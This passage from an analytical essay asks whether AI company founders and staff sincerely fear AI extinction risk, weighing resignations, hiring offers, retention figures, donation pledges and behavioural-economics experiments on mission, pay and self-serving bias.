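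The 95% assumes that people have few other reasons to give up the shares. People also leave because they are burnt out, dislike their manager or have a better offer. If 1% of nonbelievers would do the same thing for reasons like these, the observer's confidence should rise only to 67%. The figure also applies only to the person who made the sacrifice. In a company of 5,000 where half the staff believe, about 50 believers would protest and 2,450 would not, and an observer could not tell those 2,450 from the nonbelievers who also stayed.

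### The staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 signed it, and Altman returned within days.

Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. The sale would fail if the company fell apart, so signing was in most employees' financial interest whatever they thought about extinction. They also had reasons unrelated to money. Some were loyal to Altman, and refusing must have been awkward when nearly everyone else had signed. Foreign employees on common American work visas have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor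 if they lose their jobs, and Microsoft had promised to hire everyone.

If 90% of believers and 97% of the others would have signed (these numbers are again invented), a signature should lower an observer's estimate that someone is a believer from 50% to about 48%. A refusal should raise it to 77%, so the few dozen people who didn't sign are the more informative group, though some of them may have been away rather than refusing.

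The signatories complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and took this as evidence that the board was unfit to run OpenAI. Yet the Charter already implied that the mission might require OpenAI to stop competing. Selznick's test is whether people would give up an organisation when something else served its purpose better. By that test, most of the staff were more devoted to the company than to its mission.

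Someone who believed in extinction risk could still have signed the letter in good faith. If hundreds of researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have been building the same technology without a nonprofit board overseeing them, which might have been more dangerous. But the signatories themselves were threatening to make that move. The board had also not said that it dismissed Altman over extinction risk, so signing the letter did not mean taking a position on that risk.

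### The safety researchers who left OpenAI

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates that about 30 people at OpenAI were working on the safety of AGI before a wave of departures in 2024, and that only about 16 remained by August. Kokotajlo had joined the company in 2022 to work on governance and quit in April 2024. The others who left included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and Sutskever and Leike, whose team the company then dissolved. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

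Kokotajlo said the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". He suspected that many who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. He also described a chilling effect on attempts to publish research about the risks. A researcher might leave over this chilling effect because they fear extinction or because they want to publish.

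Most of these people did not give up much by leaving. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, which offered them similar work and shares that have since become extremely valuable. Their moves are better evidence of worried people leaving OpenAI and gathering at Anthropic, as Schneider's theory predicts, than of sincerity.

We can also learn little from employees who left quietly about whether they feared superintelligence or had unrelated reasons for leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares.

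Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. He told The New York Times that his vested shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. He made his decision when he expected to lose the shares, so keeping them doesn't weaken the evidence of his sincerity.

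Few people with no fear of AI would turn down $1.7 million, though some might because they hated being gagged or wanted a career as a critic. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, and someone who believes that has less use for savings. If money is worthless after a catastrophe and the catastrophe comes before they can spend it, $1.7 million is worth only as much to them as $510,000 they were sure to be able to spend. Refusing the money is evidence of sincerity partly because the sacrifice is smaller for someone who really is that pessimistic. At Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10%, the same shares would keep almost 90% of their value, so someone with Hubinger's view has nearly as much reason to hold on to them as anyone else.

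### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned in September 2026, aged 27, after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and said he was leaving the industry. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months, and none of his shares would vest until six months. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

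Many technology companies vest shares over four years. If the shares vest in equal monthly amounts, with nothing paid out before the sixth month, an eighth of them vest then. An employee with a hypothetical $4 million grant would receive $500,000 by staying two more months. Someone merely tired of the job would probably have waited, especially with a record stock-market listing approaching. Coxon's early exit is therefore much stronger evidence of belief than the resignations of researchers who, as Axios points out, left Google and other companies after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

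Coxon could afford it better than most 27-year-olds because he still owned shares in OpenAI. The shares also gave him a stake in the industry's reputation, but in the same post he accused OpenAI of recklessness, which could only hurt their value if anyone acted on it. He may have wanted attention, but he had little reason to expect so much of it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million views, and that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, roughly 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of Coxon's far greater reach to timing, including a public backlash against data centres, and warns that reach doesn't make a message more credible.

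In the resignation post that Axios quoted, Coxon described executives and senior researchers as sounding more alarmed in the office than in front of journalists. If the danger were a marketing story, they should do the opposite. This is one person's account of conversations that nobody else can check, but Hubinger and Marks supported him in public, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called his account "broadly accurate".

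His resignation is weaker evidence that Anthropic is behaving badly, because he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

News reports often group resignations like his with others that had different causes. In February 2026 CNN described a wave of AI researchers "ringing the alarm bell" as they left. The wave included Sharma, who led a safeguards research team and warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say why he was leaving. It also included Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Two of xAI's founders left the same week without giving clear reasons, and Musk said a reorganisation had required parting ways with some people. None of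 these departures is good evidence of a fear of extinction, though Sharma's comes closest.

### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered researchers at other companies enormous sums to join its new superintelligence group. OpenAI's staff faced the opposite of Kokotajlo's choice, because they could get rich by leaving.

It is unclear how much Meta offered. Altman said it was trying to lure his staff with signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest, because only a few senior people had received offers that large and the offers were more complicated than a signing bonus. He also said that OpenAI was making counteroffers. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, said it was "fake news" that he and two colleagues had received $100 million bonuses. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent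 from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) cites reports of packages worth over $300 million across four years for the most sought-after researchers.

*Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that at least nine OpenAI employees accepted jobs at Meta. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta's new group. Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, also left for Meta. Sutskever, who succeeded him, said he was flattered by companies' interest in buying the startup but wanted to see its work through.

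Altman responded with a memo to his staff predicting that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He also told them that OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation, and that there was "much, much more upside to OpenAI stock than Meta stock". Jackson mocks the double standard: "When Meta dangles cash, it's mercenary; when OpenAI does, it's mission." This criticism is fair to Altman's memo but less fair to his staff, who may not have stayed for the reason he gave them.

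Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* quotes the memo as describing the mission as "building AGI in a good way". Someone can believe in that mission without fearing extinction, so even a refusal that had nothing to do with money would show only that the person believed in the mission.

Many people did refuse Meta's offers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meta had pursued half of Chen's direct reports and that all of them had turned it down. Roytburg (2025), in *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’*, reports that Chen credited their belief in OpenAI's direction and its chances of reaching AGI first. Chen had heard nobody, even among those with offers, say that Meta would get there first. Expecting OpenAI to win is a good reason for an ambitious person or an investor to stay, but a strange one for somebody whose main worry is a race to AGI.

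A researcher who turns down a rival's offer may expect to make more money by staying. Suppose they have $20 million of OpenAI shares and would have to give them up to accept $100 million from Meta. If they expect the shares to triple to $60 million, refusing suggests that they value the mission, their colleagues or winning at $40 million or more. If they expect the shares to rise sixfold to $120 million, staying pays better, and we can't infer anything about their other motives from the refusal.

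Such expectations were plausible. Amodei said that summer that many Anthropic employees had refused even to talk to Meta, and that the company would not match individual offers. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and it went public in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 24 times as much. A stake worth $5 million at the earlier valuation could have grown to about $120 million, before dilution from new shares. Employees who turned Meta down ended up rich whether they did so on principle or out of greed.

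Some of those who moved may not have been greedy either. Zuckerberg said that recruits wanted few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible, which is what people who love research want. Chloe, the hypothetical engineer who loves the work but doesn't believe in the danger, might have gone to Meta for the chips but turned down the same money from a bank. Two researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, left Meta for OpenAI within about a month of joining.

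A refusal can also be temporary. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Two months later, Tulloch joined Meta.

Gizmodo wrote that Zuckerberg was betting "every missionary has a price" and seemed to be winning. Nine departures can't show that he was, because estimating how many OpenAI researchers put money first would require knowing how many received offers, how large the offers were, and what each person expected to earn by staying. Chen also had an interest in publicising the refusals, as Zuckerberg did in publicising the hires.

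### How many employees stay

Retention figures cover far more people than these stories do. In May 2025, SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles and similar data, published the share of employees still at each company after two years.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

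SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse.

Anthropic's retention rate was the highest, which fits the idea that its staff are the most committed to their company's mission. But DeepMind's was only two points lower, although the leaders of its parent company hardly ever mention extinction. According to Business Insider, DeepMind has stopped some of its British staff from working for competitors for up to a year after they leave, which gives them a reason to stay whatever they believe. Meta dismissed thousands of people as low performers in early 2025, and dismissals lower retention as much as resignations do. The figures also include employees outside research, and they predate Meta's offers and most of the rise in Anthropic's value.

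Even so, the retention figures are a useful baseline for the departures Kokotajlo counted. If OpenAI's employees left at a steady rate and 67% remained after two years, about 12% would leave in eight months, or about four people out of 30. Kokotajlo counted about 14. The safety researchers were leaving more than three times as fast as their colleagues, so chance and ordinary job-hopping are poor explanations for their departures.

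High retention can also result from employees having no better offers. OpenAI runs a six-month residency for about 30 people a year from fields such as physics and neuroscience, and pays them at an annual rate of $210,000. Lazarus reports that every resident OpenAI offered a permanent job had accepted. Most of them had never worked in AI and were unlikely to have a $100 million offer from Meta.

### Promises to give the money away

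Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. At the offer price in November 2026, the pledge was worth $112 billion. If they keep it, they will have made one of the largest gifts in history, and their remaining shares would still be worth about $28 billion at that price, or $4 billion each on average.

The founders can also change their minds. Anthropic's share prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The founders have not decided when they will give, or to whom. They can also give the shares away without losing control of the company, because each founder can help direct its special controlling vote while keeping just 2% of the ordinary shares held at the listing, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth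 nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). A founder who cared about power but not money would therefore give up almost nothing they valued by keeping the pledge.

Amodei outlined the pledge in a January 2026 essay in which he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He did not give extinction as a reason for it. The pledge is modest evidence that money is not the founders' main motive, but it is little evidence of whether they think AI could kill everyone, since a person can want to share a fortune without fearing the technology that produced it.

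Amodei and Kaplan's interest in charity goes back a long way. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) recounts Kaplan's memory of a car journey when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed which causes could do the most good. Neither had any money to give away. Like Amodei's 2013 conversation about superintelligence, this is more convincing evidence of his sincerity than what he has said since becoming a billionaire, though Kaplan told the story only in 2025.

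About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a share-donation programme. For each share they pledge, the company adds three for longer-serving employees and one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which at the same share price is roughly 9% of what all staff hold. A longer-serving employee who gives $1 million directs $4 million to charity, so the programme appeals to anyone who cares about a cause, and a large donation is less of a sacrifice than it looks. Shareholders bear the cost of the extra shares. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, found that cost among the company's reported expenses before it went public.

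Little of this money had reached charities by late November 2026. Many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring, and the founders may have to wait up to a year from the listing. Even then, many gifts will go first into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Anthropic had begun paying out a separate $50 million commitment, starting with $500,000 for a food bank and other local causes.

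A completed gift is much better evidence of sincerity than a pledge because the donor can't take it back. In 2025, Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, though they were already billionaires.

Employees' choices in spring 2027 will reveal more. Someone who thinks there is a serious chance of extinction within ten years has reason to give quickly to people trying to prevent it. Donors who care about malaria or farm animals may be just as generous and sincere, but their gifts will be little evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

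### Would a believer quit?

People who say that a true believer would refuse to build AI assume that far more believers would leave than the 2% in the earlier example. If 90% would leave, an observer who gave someone a 50% chance of being a believer should lower that to 9% after seeing them stay.

The cases of the people who have done most to prove their belief suggest that the true figure is much lower. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years before he risked $1.7 million. He had started to think about leaving before the board crisis of November 2023 and regrets not leaving then, but he doesn't regret joining and thinks he "probably made a positive difference". Coxon spent about three years in the industry. For most of their careers, both men would have counted as employees whose conduct showed that they weren't worried.

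Some people have also joined an AI company after years of studying the danger from outside. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked from 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. There he wrote a report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He first put the chance at about 5% and later at more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design Claude's character. He could have kept a respectable job in the same field, and the move may have brought him money, but he reached his estimate before he had any stake in Anthropic.

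The scientists who built the American atomic bomb show that people can fear what they are building and carry on. In July 1945, 70 of them signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared that using the bomb would open the way to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist to have left the project on moral grounds. The comparison with AI researchers is imperfect, because those who stayed had a war to win.

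AI researchers who stay at their labs usually explain that choice by arguing that AI is safer in their hands than in someone else's. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls their situation a trap and rejects the charge of hypocrisy.

The argument refutes the claim that believers must quit, but people can still accept it for bad reasons. Coxon thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead. Kokotajlo told Goldman that companies naturally conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Both were describing what looks like a self-serving belief, and neither accused former colleagues of lying.

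The objection has more force against some employees than others. A believer who works on alignment can claim to reduce the danger directly, even if the company as a whole increases it, but one who works on pretraining, as Coxon did, has to rely entirely on the argument about competitors. That person could also ask to move to safety work, and would give up much less than by resigning. If 30% of believers in pretraining jobs would either leave or change teams, an observer who started at 50% and saw someone stay in the same job should lower the probability that the person believed to about 41%. That drop is larger than half a point, but still far too small to show that anyone is lying.

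## Experiments on mission, pay and self-serving belief

AI researchers choose their employers, so an outsider can't easily tell whether an employee who isn't worried about extinction lost that fear at the company or never had it. Researchers studying other workplaces have avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person, or by randomly assigning people to employers, pay or sides of a dispute. Their subjects were biologists, freelancers, students and accountants.

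### What people give up for work they value

Ordinary pay records can't show whether scientists accept less money for work they enjoy, because the ablest scientists tend to get better offers of every kind. In a made-up example, two biologists each have two job offers, one that lets them do their own research and one that doesn't. The abler biologist can earn $90,000 with the research or $100,000 without it, and the other can earn $60,000 or $70,000. If the abler one takes the research job and the other doesn't, the records show $90,000 for the job with research and $70,000 for the job without it. Research then appears to raise pay by $20,000, although either biologist would earn $10,000 less by choosing it.

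Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing the job offers each postdoctoral biologist in a group had received. Offers that gave more room for science came with lower wages, even among jobs outside universities. The result depended on comparing each biologist's offers with one another.

So people do give up pay for things they value, but Stern's biologists gave it up for science rather than for a cause. Chloe, the invented engineer who loves research and doesn't fear extinction, would have taken the same pay cut. A researcher who turned down money to work at Anthropic may likewise have wanted to work on its research problems and use its computers.

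*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) came closer to testing the appeal of a cause. Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked 434 American workers for the lowest payment they would accept for a minute of interpreting images. Most of them had first read about the company's gifts to charity. She then drew a wage at random and gave the job only to workers who had said they would accept it, so nobody could gain by misstating their price.

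Workers who had read about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for, but a gap of this size could fairly easily arise by chance. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect ratings. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, and reading about the charity cut that premium by about 6 cents.

Burbano's other experiment used a real start-up that was hiring for data entry. Some of the 79 applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' average of $131. A few very high bids account for much of this difference, which shrank to about $30 when she excluded extreme bids and adjusted for the applicants' characteristics. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, which may have affected the bids too.

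The workers may have asked for less pay because they trusted the employer, rather than to support a good cause. In a survey after the first experiment, 46% of those who had read about the charity said they took it as a sign that the employer was trustworthy. Those who expected the company to treat its workers well asked for less. Burbano points out that even an entirely selfish person wants a fair employer. Dev, the invented engineer who joined for the shares, might therefore accept a lower offer from a company with a noble mission because he expects it to keep its promises about those shares.

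Burbano used real jobs partly because people often act differently in real situations than they say they would in hypothetical ones, especially when the choice involves helping others. Anthropic's interview question about its stock falling to zero is hypothetical.

### How far money can replace belief

Besley and Ghatak's model implies that employers must pay more to get effort from workers who don't share their mission. Carpenter and Gong tested this in *Motivating Agents* (2013; published in the Journal of Labor Economics in 2016). They needed a mission that some people would actively oppose, unlike curing cancer, so they used the 2012 American presidential election.

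Researchers surveyed students at Middlebury College about their politics. Starting about two weeks later, 207 of the students came in to address and stuff campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio. The researchers randomly assigned each student to work for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Everyone got $20 for 15 minutes' work, and some also got 50 cents or a dollar for each letter they completed.

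| Average letters completed | $20 only | $20 plus a payment per letter |
|---|---|---|
| For the candidate they favoured | 14.65 | 16.57 |
| For the candidate they opposed | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Across both pay schemes, students working for the candidate they supported completed 72% more letters than students working for the candidate they opposed. Paying per letter raised output by 86% among opponents but by only 13% among supporters. Even so, opponents who were paid per letter completed fewer letters than supporters who were not.

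These results fit a scale from missionary to mercenary better than they fit Silicon Valley's division of people into two kinds. A supporter who stuffed 15 letters for Obama and would have stuffed 17 for a bonus still sincerely supported him. Even among students working for a candidate they opposed, with no payment per letter, 59% completed at least one. Most people at an AI company presumably fall between these extremes, and they may move along the scale when they get a new job offer or the share price jumps.

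Carpenter and Gong also found no sign that money weakened the supporters' motivation, a common worry about paying people for work they believe in. But the supporters may already have been working about as fast as they could. In an unpaid practice round for the college, whose mission all the students endorsed, they averaged about 14 letters, so there was little room for a bonus to speed anyone up.

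The 72% gap would exaggerate the difference between Anna, who fears extinction, and a typical colleague. Leo Gao described most of OpenAI's staff as indifferent to the danger, which is different from opposing efforts to prevent it. The students in the experiment who most resemble such staff are those who were offered $100 to split with a campaign and kept all of it. They completed 12.8 letters on average, whichever candidate they worked for. Students with stronger views completed 15.8 for their own candidate, 23% more than the indifferent students, and 7.3 for the other. This comparison is less secure because the experiment did not randomly assign strength of feeling.

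Other experiments suggest that the match between a worker and a good cause matters even less. Cassar's *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* found that a prosocial mission let employers pay less, but that workers given the mission they preferred tried no harder than workers given one at random, and neither did people selected for being motivated. This need not contradict Carpenter and Gong's result, because a worker who would rather help another charity has much less reason to slack than a Democrat working for Romney. Hardly anyone opposes the mission to "benefit all of humanity", so it could motivate an OpenAI engineer who has never worried about extinction.

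*What drives motivated agents* (Koppel and Regner, 2019) reports an experiment in which workers responded mostly to whether their employer shared their mission. If that holds at AI companies, leaders have a reason to say they fear extinction whether or not they do, since employees who fear it will work harder for a boss who seems to agree.

### Reading the evidence from one side

Tests for lying can't detect a self-serving belief, but researchers can test for one by giving everyone the same facts and varying when each person learns what they stand to gain. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues did this in 1995. Autor (2006) describes the design in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*.

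Pairs of subjects read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They guessed what a judge had awarded, said what they thought a fair settlement would be, and then had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement for real money, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 was imposed. Anyone whose guess came within $5,000 of that figure earned an extra dollar, so deliberately skewing a guess could cost them that dollar.

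Some subjects learned which side they were on before they read the case. The others learned it only after they had read the case and made their guesses, just before negotiating. Everyone had the same financial interest in winning by the time they bargained, so any difference between the groups must have come from what happened while they were reading. The pairs who had known their sides from the start reached fewer settlements. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

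*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed this and related experiments and concluded that the bias came from people evaluating information selectively. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a remedy in a later experiment with the same lawsuit and 49 pairs of business students. Half the students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

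| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed their weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponent to show it but seemed to think they were immune. So although Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk that money had swayed them, it may still have influenced their later judgements.

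The original experiment has held up only partly. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated it in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. People who knew their side early again settled less often, and the way they weighed the legal arguments fully explained the difference. But the effect was much smaller, and a statistical test that combined the old and new evidence favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication successful, which is generous given these results. The bias probably exists, but the early experiments probably exaggerate how much it changes what people do.

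### Between sincerity and pretence

Babcock and Loewenstein also found this bias among trained professionals, in a field study of teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania. The two sides disagreed about which other school districts made a fair comparison. Autor points out that such statements may be strategic, since a union negotiator can name districts that pay teachers well without believing that they are comparable.

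*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) compares people's public judgements with their private ones. Participants in the first experiment came from a major accounting firm, and accountants are supposed to be impartial even when a client pays them. Affiliation with an interested party easily swayed people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

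The accounting study suggests that AI researchers might sincerely believe estimates of extinction risk that they would not have reached if they had nothing to gain. People arguing about these researchers usually consider only whether they mean what they say or are pretending. The table uses invented numbers for four researchers who all tell a journalist that the chance of extinction is 10%.

| Researcher | Tells a journalist | Writes in an anonymous survey | Would think with no stake |
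|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and unbiased | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Pretending | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Sincere, but interests raise the estimate | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Sincere, but interests lower the estimate | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Anonymous answers or a diary would reveal only whether someone is pretending to hold a belief. When a founder's private letters match their speeches, that is good evidence that the founder isn't lying, but little evidence about whether self-interest has biased their beliefs.

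### Which way an estimate would move

Money can make AI researchers overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it. Shares in an AI company are worth more if governments leave it alone, and it is also more comfortable to think that one's work is harmless. But a safety researcher's budget and standing depend on the danger being serious, as do donations to the nonprofits that campaign about it. An engineer may also enjoy thinking that their work will decide the fate of humanity.

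A slight bias can have a large effect if it acts on every new piece of evidence. Suppose two honest researchers both start by putting extinction risk at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Over several years they see the same five alarming results, each of which should double the odds, and the same five reassuring ones, each of which should halve them. An unbiased reader would end at 20%. The first researcher works on making models more capable and lets each alarming result multiply the odds by only 1.5. The odds end up at 0.25 × (1.5 ÷ 2)⁵, or about 0.06, which is a probability of 6%. The second works on safety, discounts the reassuring results to the same degree, and ends at 51%.

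The bargaining experiments also suggest that it matters whether people form a view before or after they gain a stake in it. Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk years before he joined Anthropic, so he resembles the subjects who read the case before learning their side. Someone who first thinks about extinction after accepting a large grant of shares resembles the subjects who knew their side from the start. Carlsmith's early estimate deserves more trust for that reason, although his job at Anthropic could still bias how he reads evidence that has come out since.

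Self-interest could also bias a researcher's view of their own role while barely changing their p(doom). Suppose that without a stake they would put the chance of extinction at 20% if they stay away and 20.01% if they join, in which case they should refuse the job. If self-interest lowers the second figure to 19.99%, then by the safer-hands argument they should take it. No survey of p(doom) could detect a change of 0.02 percentage points. Coxon and Kokotajlo described this kind of bias in their former colleagues. It is probably more common than a distorted view of the danger itself, because a worried person needs no other bias to justify staying.

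### What carries over to AI companies

The experiments show that these effects can happen, but their sizes almost certainly don't carry over to AI companies. The workers Burbano studied were bargaining over cents or around a hundred dollars, while many Anthropic employees hold shares worth millions. Larger sums give people more reason to deceive themselves, but they may also matter less to people who are already rich, as Gao's account of OpenAI suggests. We can't determine which effect is stronger from an experiment that paid a dollar per letter.

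Company shares also differ from a payment per letter because one engineer among 5,000 can hardly change the share price by working harder, so shares mostly reward people for staying until their shares vest. Carpenter and Gong's results are therefore a poor guide to how hard Dev works, but a better guide to whether he would work there at all.

Stern's comparison would be difficult to repeat in AI because it needs people with several job offers that differ in the thing they care about, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Most of those companies offer interesting work, very high pay and a mission. Meta's offers in 2025 were a rare exception, but they are hard to interpret.

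Outside the laboratory, lawyers' predictions lean towards their own clients, but Spamann (2024) notes the objection that lawyers choose whom to work for. They may have taken cases they already thought were strong. Similarly, AI company staff who are calm about extinction risk may be biased by their shares, or may have joined because they were already calm. The experiments show that bias is possible, but not how much of the staff's calm it explains.

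Lawyers can test their predictions against verdicts, but Babcock and colleagues doubted that even this would cure self-serving bias, since people would need many disappointing rulings before they blamed their own judgement rather than the judge's. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so AI researchers have to learn from smaller events such as the Hugging Face break-in. Depending on how worried they already are, people can read that event as a warning or as proof that companies catch problems in time.

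AI researchers would die too if AI caused human extinction, and their defenders sometimes argue that this gives them every reason to judge the risk accurately. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that they are knowingly building something deadly for money, but it is much weaker evidence against self-serving belief. Suppose one researcher's work raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. A researcher who wrongly believes the work is harmless adds only that much to their own chance of dying, and keeps a job that may be worth millions. Almost all of the danger they face comes from what everyone else does, and they would face it whatever they believed.

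## Records and studies that would settle the dispute

Most people who argue about the AI companies' founding beliefs make one of four claims. Each is compatible with almost anything a founder might say in an interview, but for each there is a particular observation that would cast serious doubt on it.

| Claim | What would count against it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring diluted the belief | Recent recruits were as worried on arrival as early staff had been on theirs | Interview notes; surveys of new hires |
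| The founders changed their minds | Their private messages and forecasts put the danger as high now as they did at the start | Dated internal messages |
| The belief was never sincere | People express it just as often when nobody can identify them, or when it costs them money | Protected surveys; choices with real stakes |
| The belief is sincere but self-serving | People's views of the danger, and of their own effect on it, stay the same when their financial stake changes | The same people's answers before and after share grants and sales |

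More than one claim can be true at once. For example, founders could be as frightened as ever while most of their staff are indifferent.

The claim that money distorts beliefs about extinction risk is the hardest to test, because people who sell their shares or resign may already have changed their minds. Comparing employees by when they received their shares would avoid this problem. Suppose a company gives two engineers $1 million in shares each, one just before investors raise its valuation from $60 billion to $180 billion and one just after. If the company later lists at $1.5 trillion, the first engineer's shares are worth $25 million and the second's about $8.3 million, ignoring dilution. The difference is mostly due to luck. If money distorts beliefs, people who joined just before such a jump should on average be less worried about extinction than those who joined just after. Finding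 no difference would be weaker evidence against the claim, since both groups would be rich.

### Records that exist but are closed

Companies and their contractors already hold records that bear on these claims, or would if they kept them properly.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | Likeliest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring interview notes | Recruiting teams | Whether later candidates voiced less fear | Voluntary release without names |
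| Declined offers, with reasons | Recruiters and the candidates | Whether worried people refuse to join | Candidates publishing their own reasons |
| Exit interviews | Personnel departments | Whether worried people leave faster | Employment lawsuits |
| Share sales and donations | Share administrators, brokers, charitable funds | Whether people act as if time were short | Securities filings, for directors and top executives |
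| Internal staff surveys | Personnel departments and survey firms | Trends in belief, if anyone asked about it | Voluntary release |
| Dated internal messages | Companies and some former staff | What people said before they had a reason to pretend | Courts |

Interview notes record only what candidates chose to say, and an interviewer who rejects someone for worrying too much may write that the person was a poor fit. Changes in the interview questions are easier to interpret. If a company asked every candidate about catastrophe in 2021 but no longer did by 2026, it had stopped selecting for that concern, whatever the candidates answered.

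Records of declined job offers would test Leo Gao's claim that many people who take extinction risk seriously refuse to join OpenAI. But a candidate who thinks a company is reckless may politely give another reason for declining.

Courts have opened the most records so far, but only because Musk sued, and lawyers chose the extracts. A lawsuit about what executives believed would produce better evidence. For example, if Anthropic's shareholders claimed that the company had misled them about existential risk, its executives' private opinions would be directly relevant.

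Share prospectuses contain what investors need to know, so they are unlikely to include how many engineers worry about extinction risk. Now that Anthropic is listed, American securities rules require its directors and senior officers to report their share sales and gifts, usually within two business days. Most other employees don't have to report theirs.

Regulators can demand documents without waiting for a lawsuit. Delaware's attorney general, who set safety conditions for OpenAI's restructuring, could ask how the directors weighed a particular safety objection, but might never publish the answer.

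Laws that protect employees who report wrongdoing or danger are poorly suited to revealing whether a company's beliefs have faded. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks. But an employee who leaked an internal opinion survey might have no protection, because colleagues who have stopped worrying aren't breaking any law.

Companies could also release records voluntarily, though they would be tempted to pick flattering ones. To prevent this, a company could let outside researchers choose the search terms and draw 500 messages at random from each year. Readers would then score how much concern each message expressed, without knowing who wrote it or when. This method would avoid the selection that makes court exhibits hard to interpret, but it could not recover messages that staff had deleted or conversations they had moved to the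 phone.

### A survey that follows people

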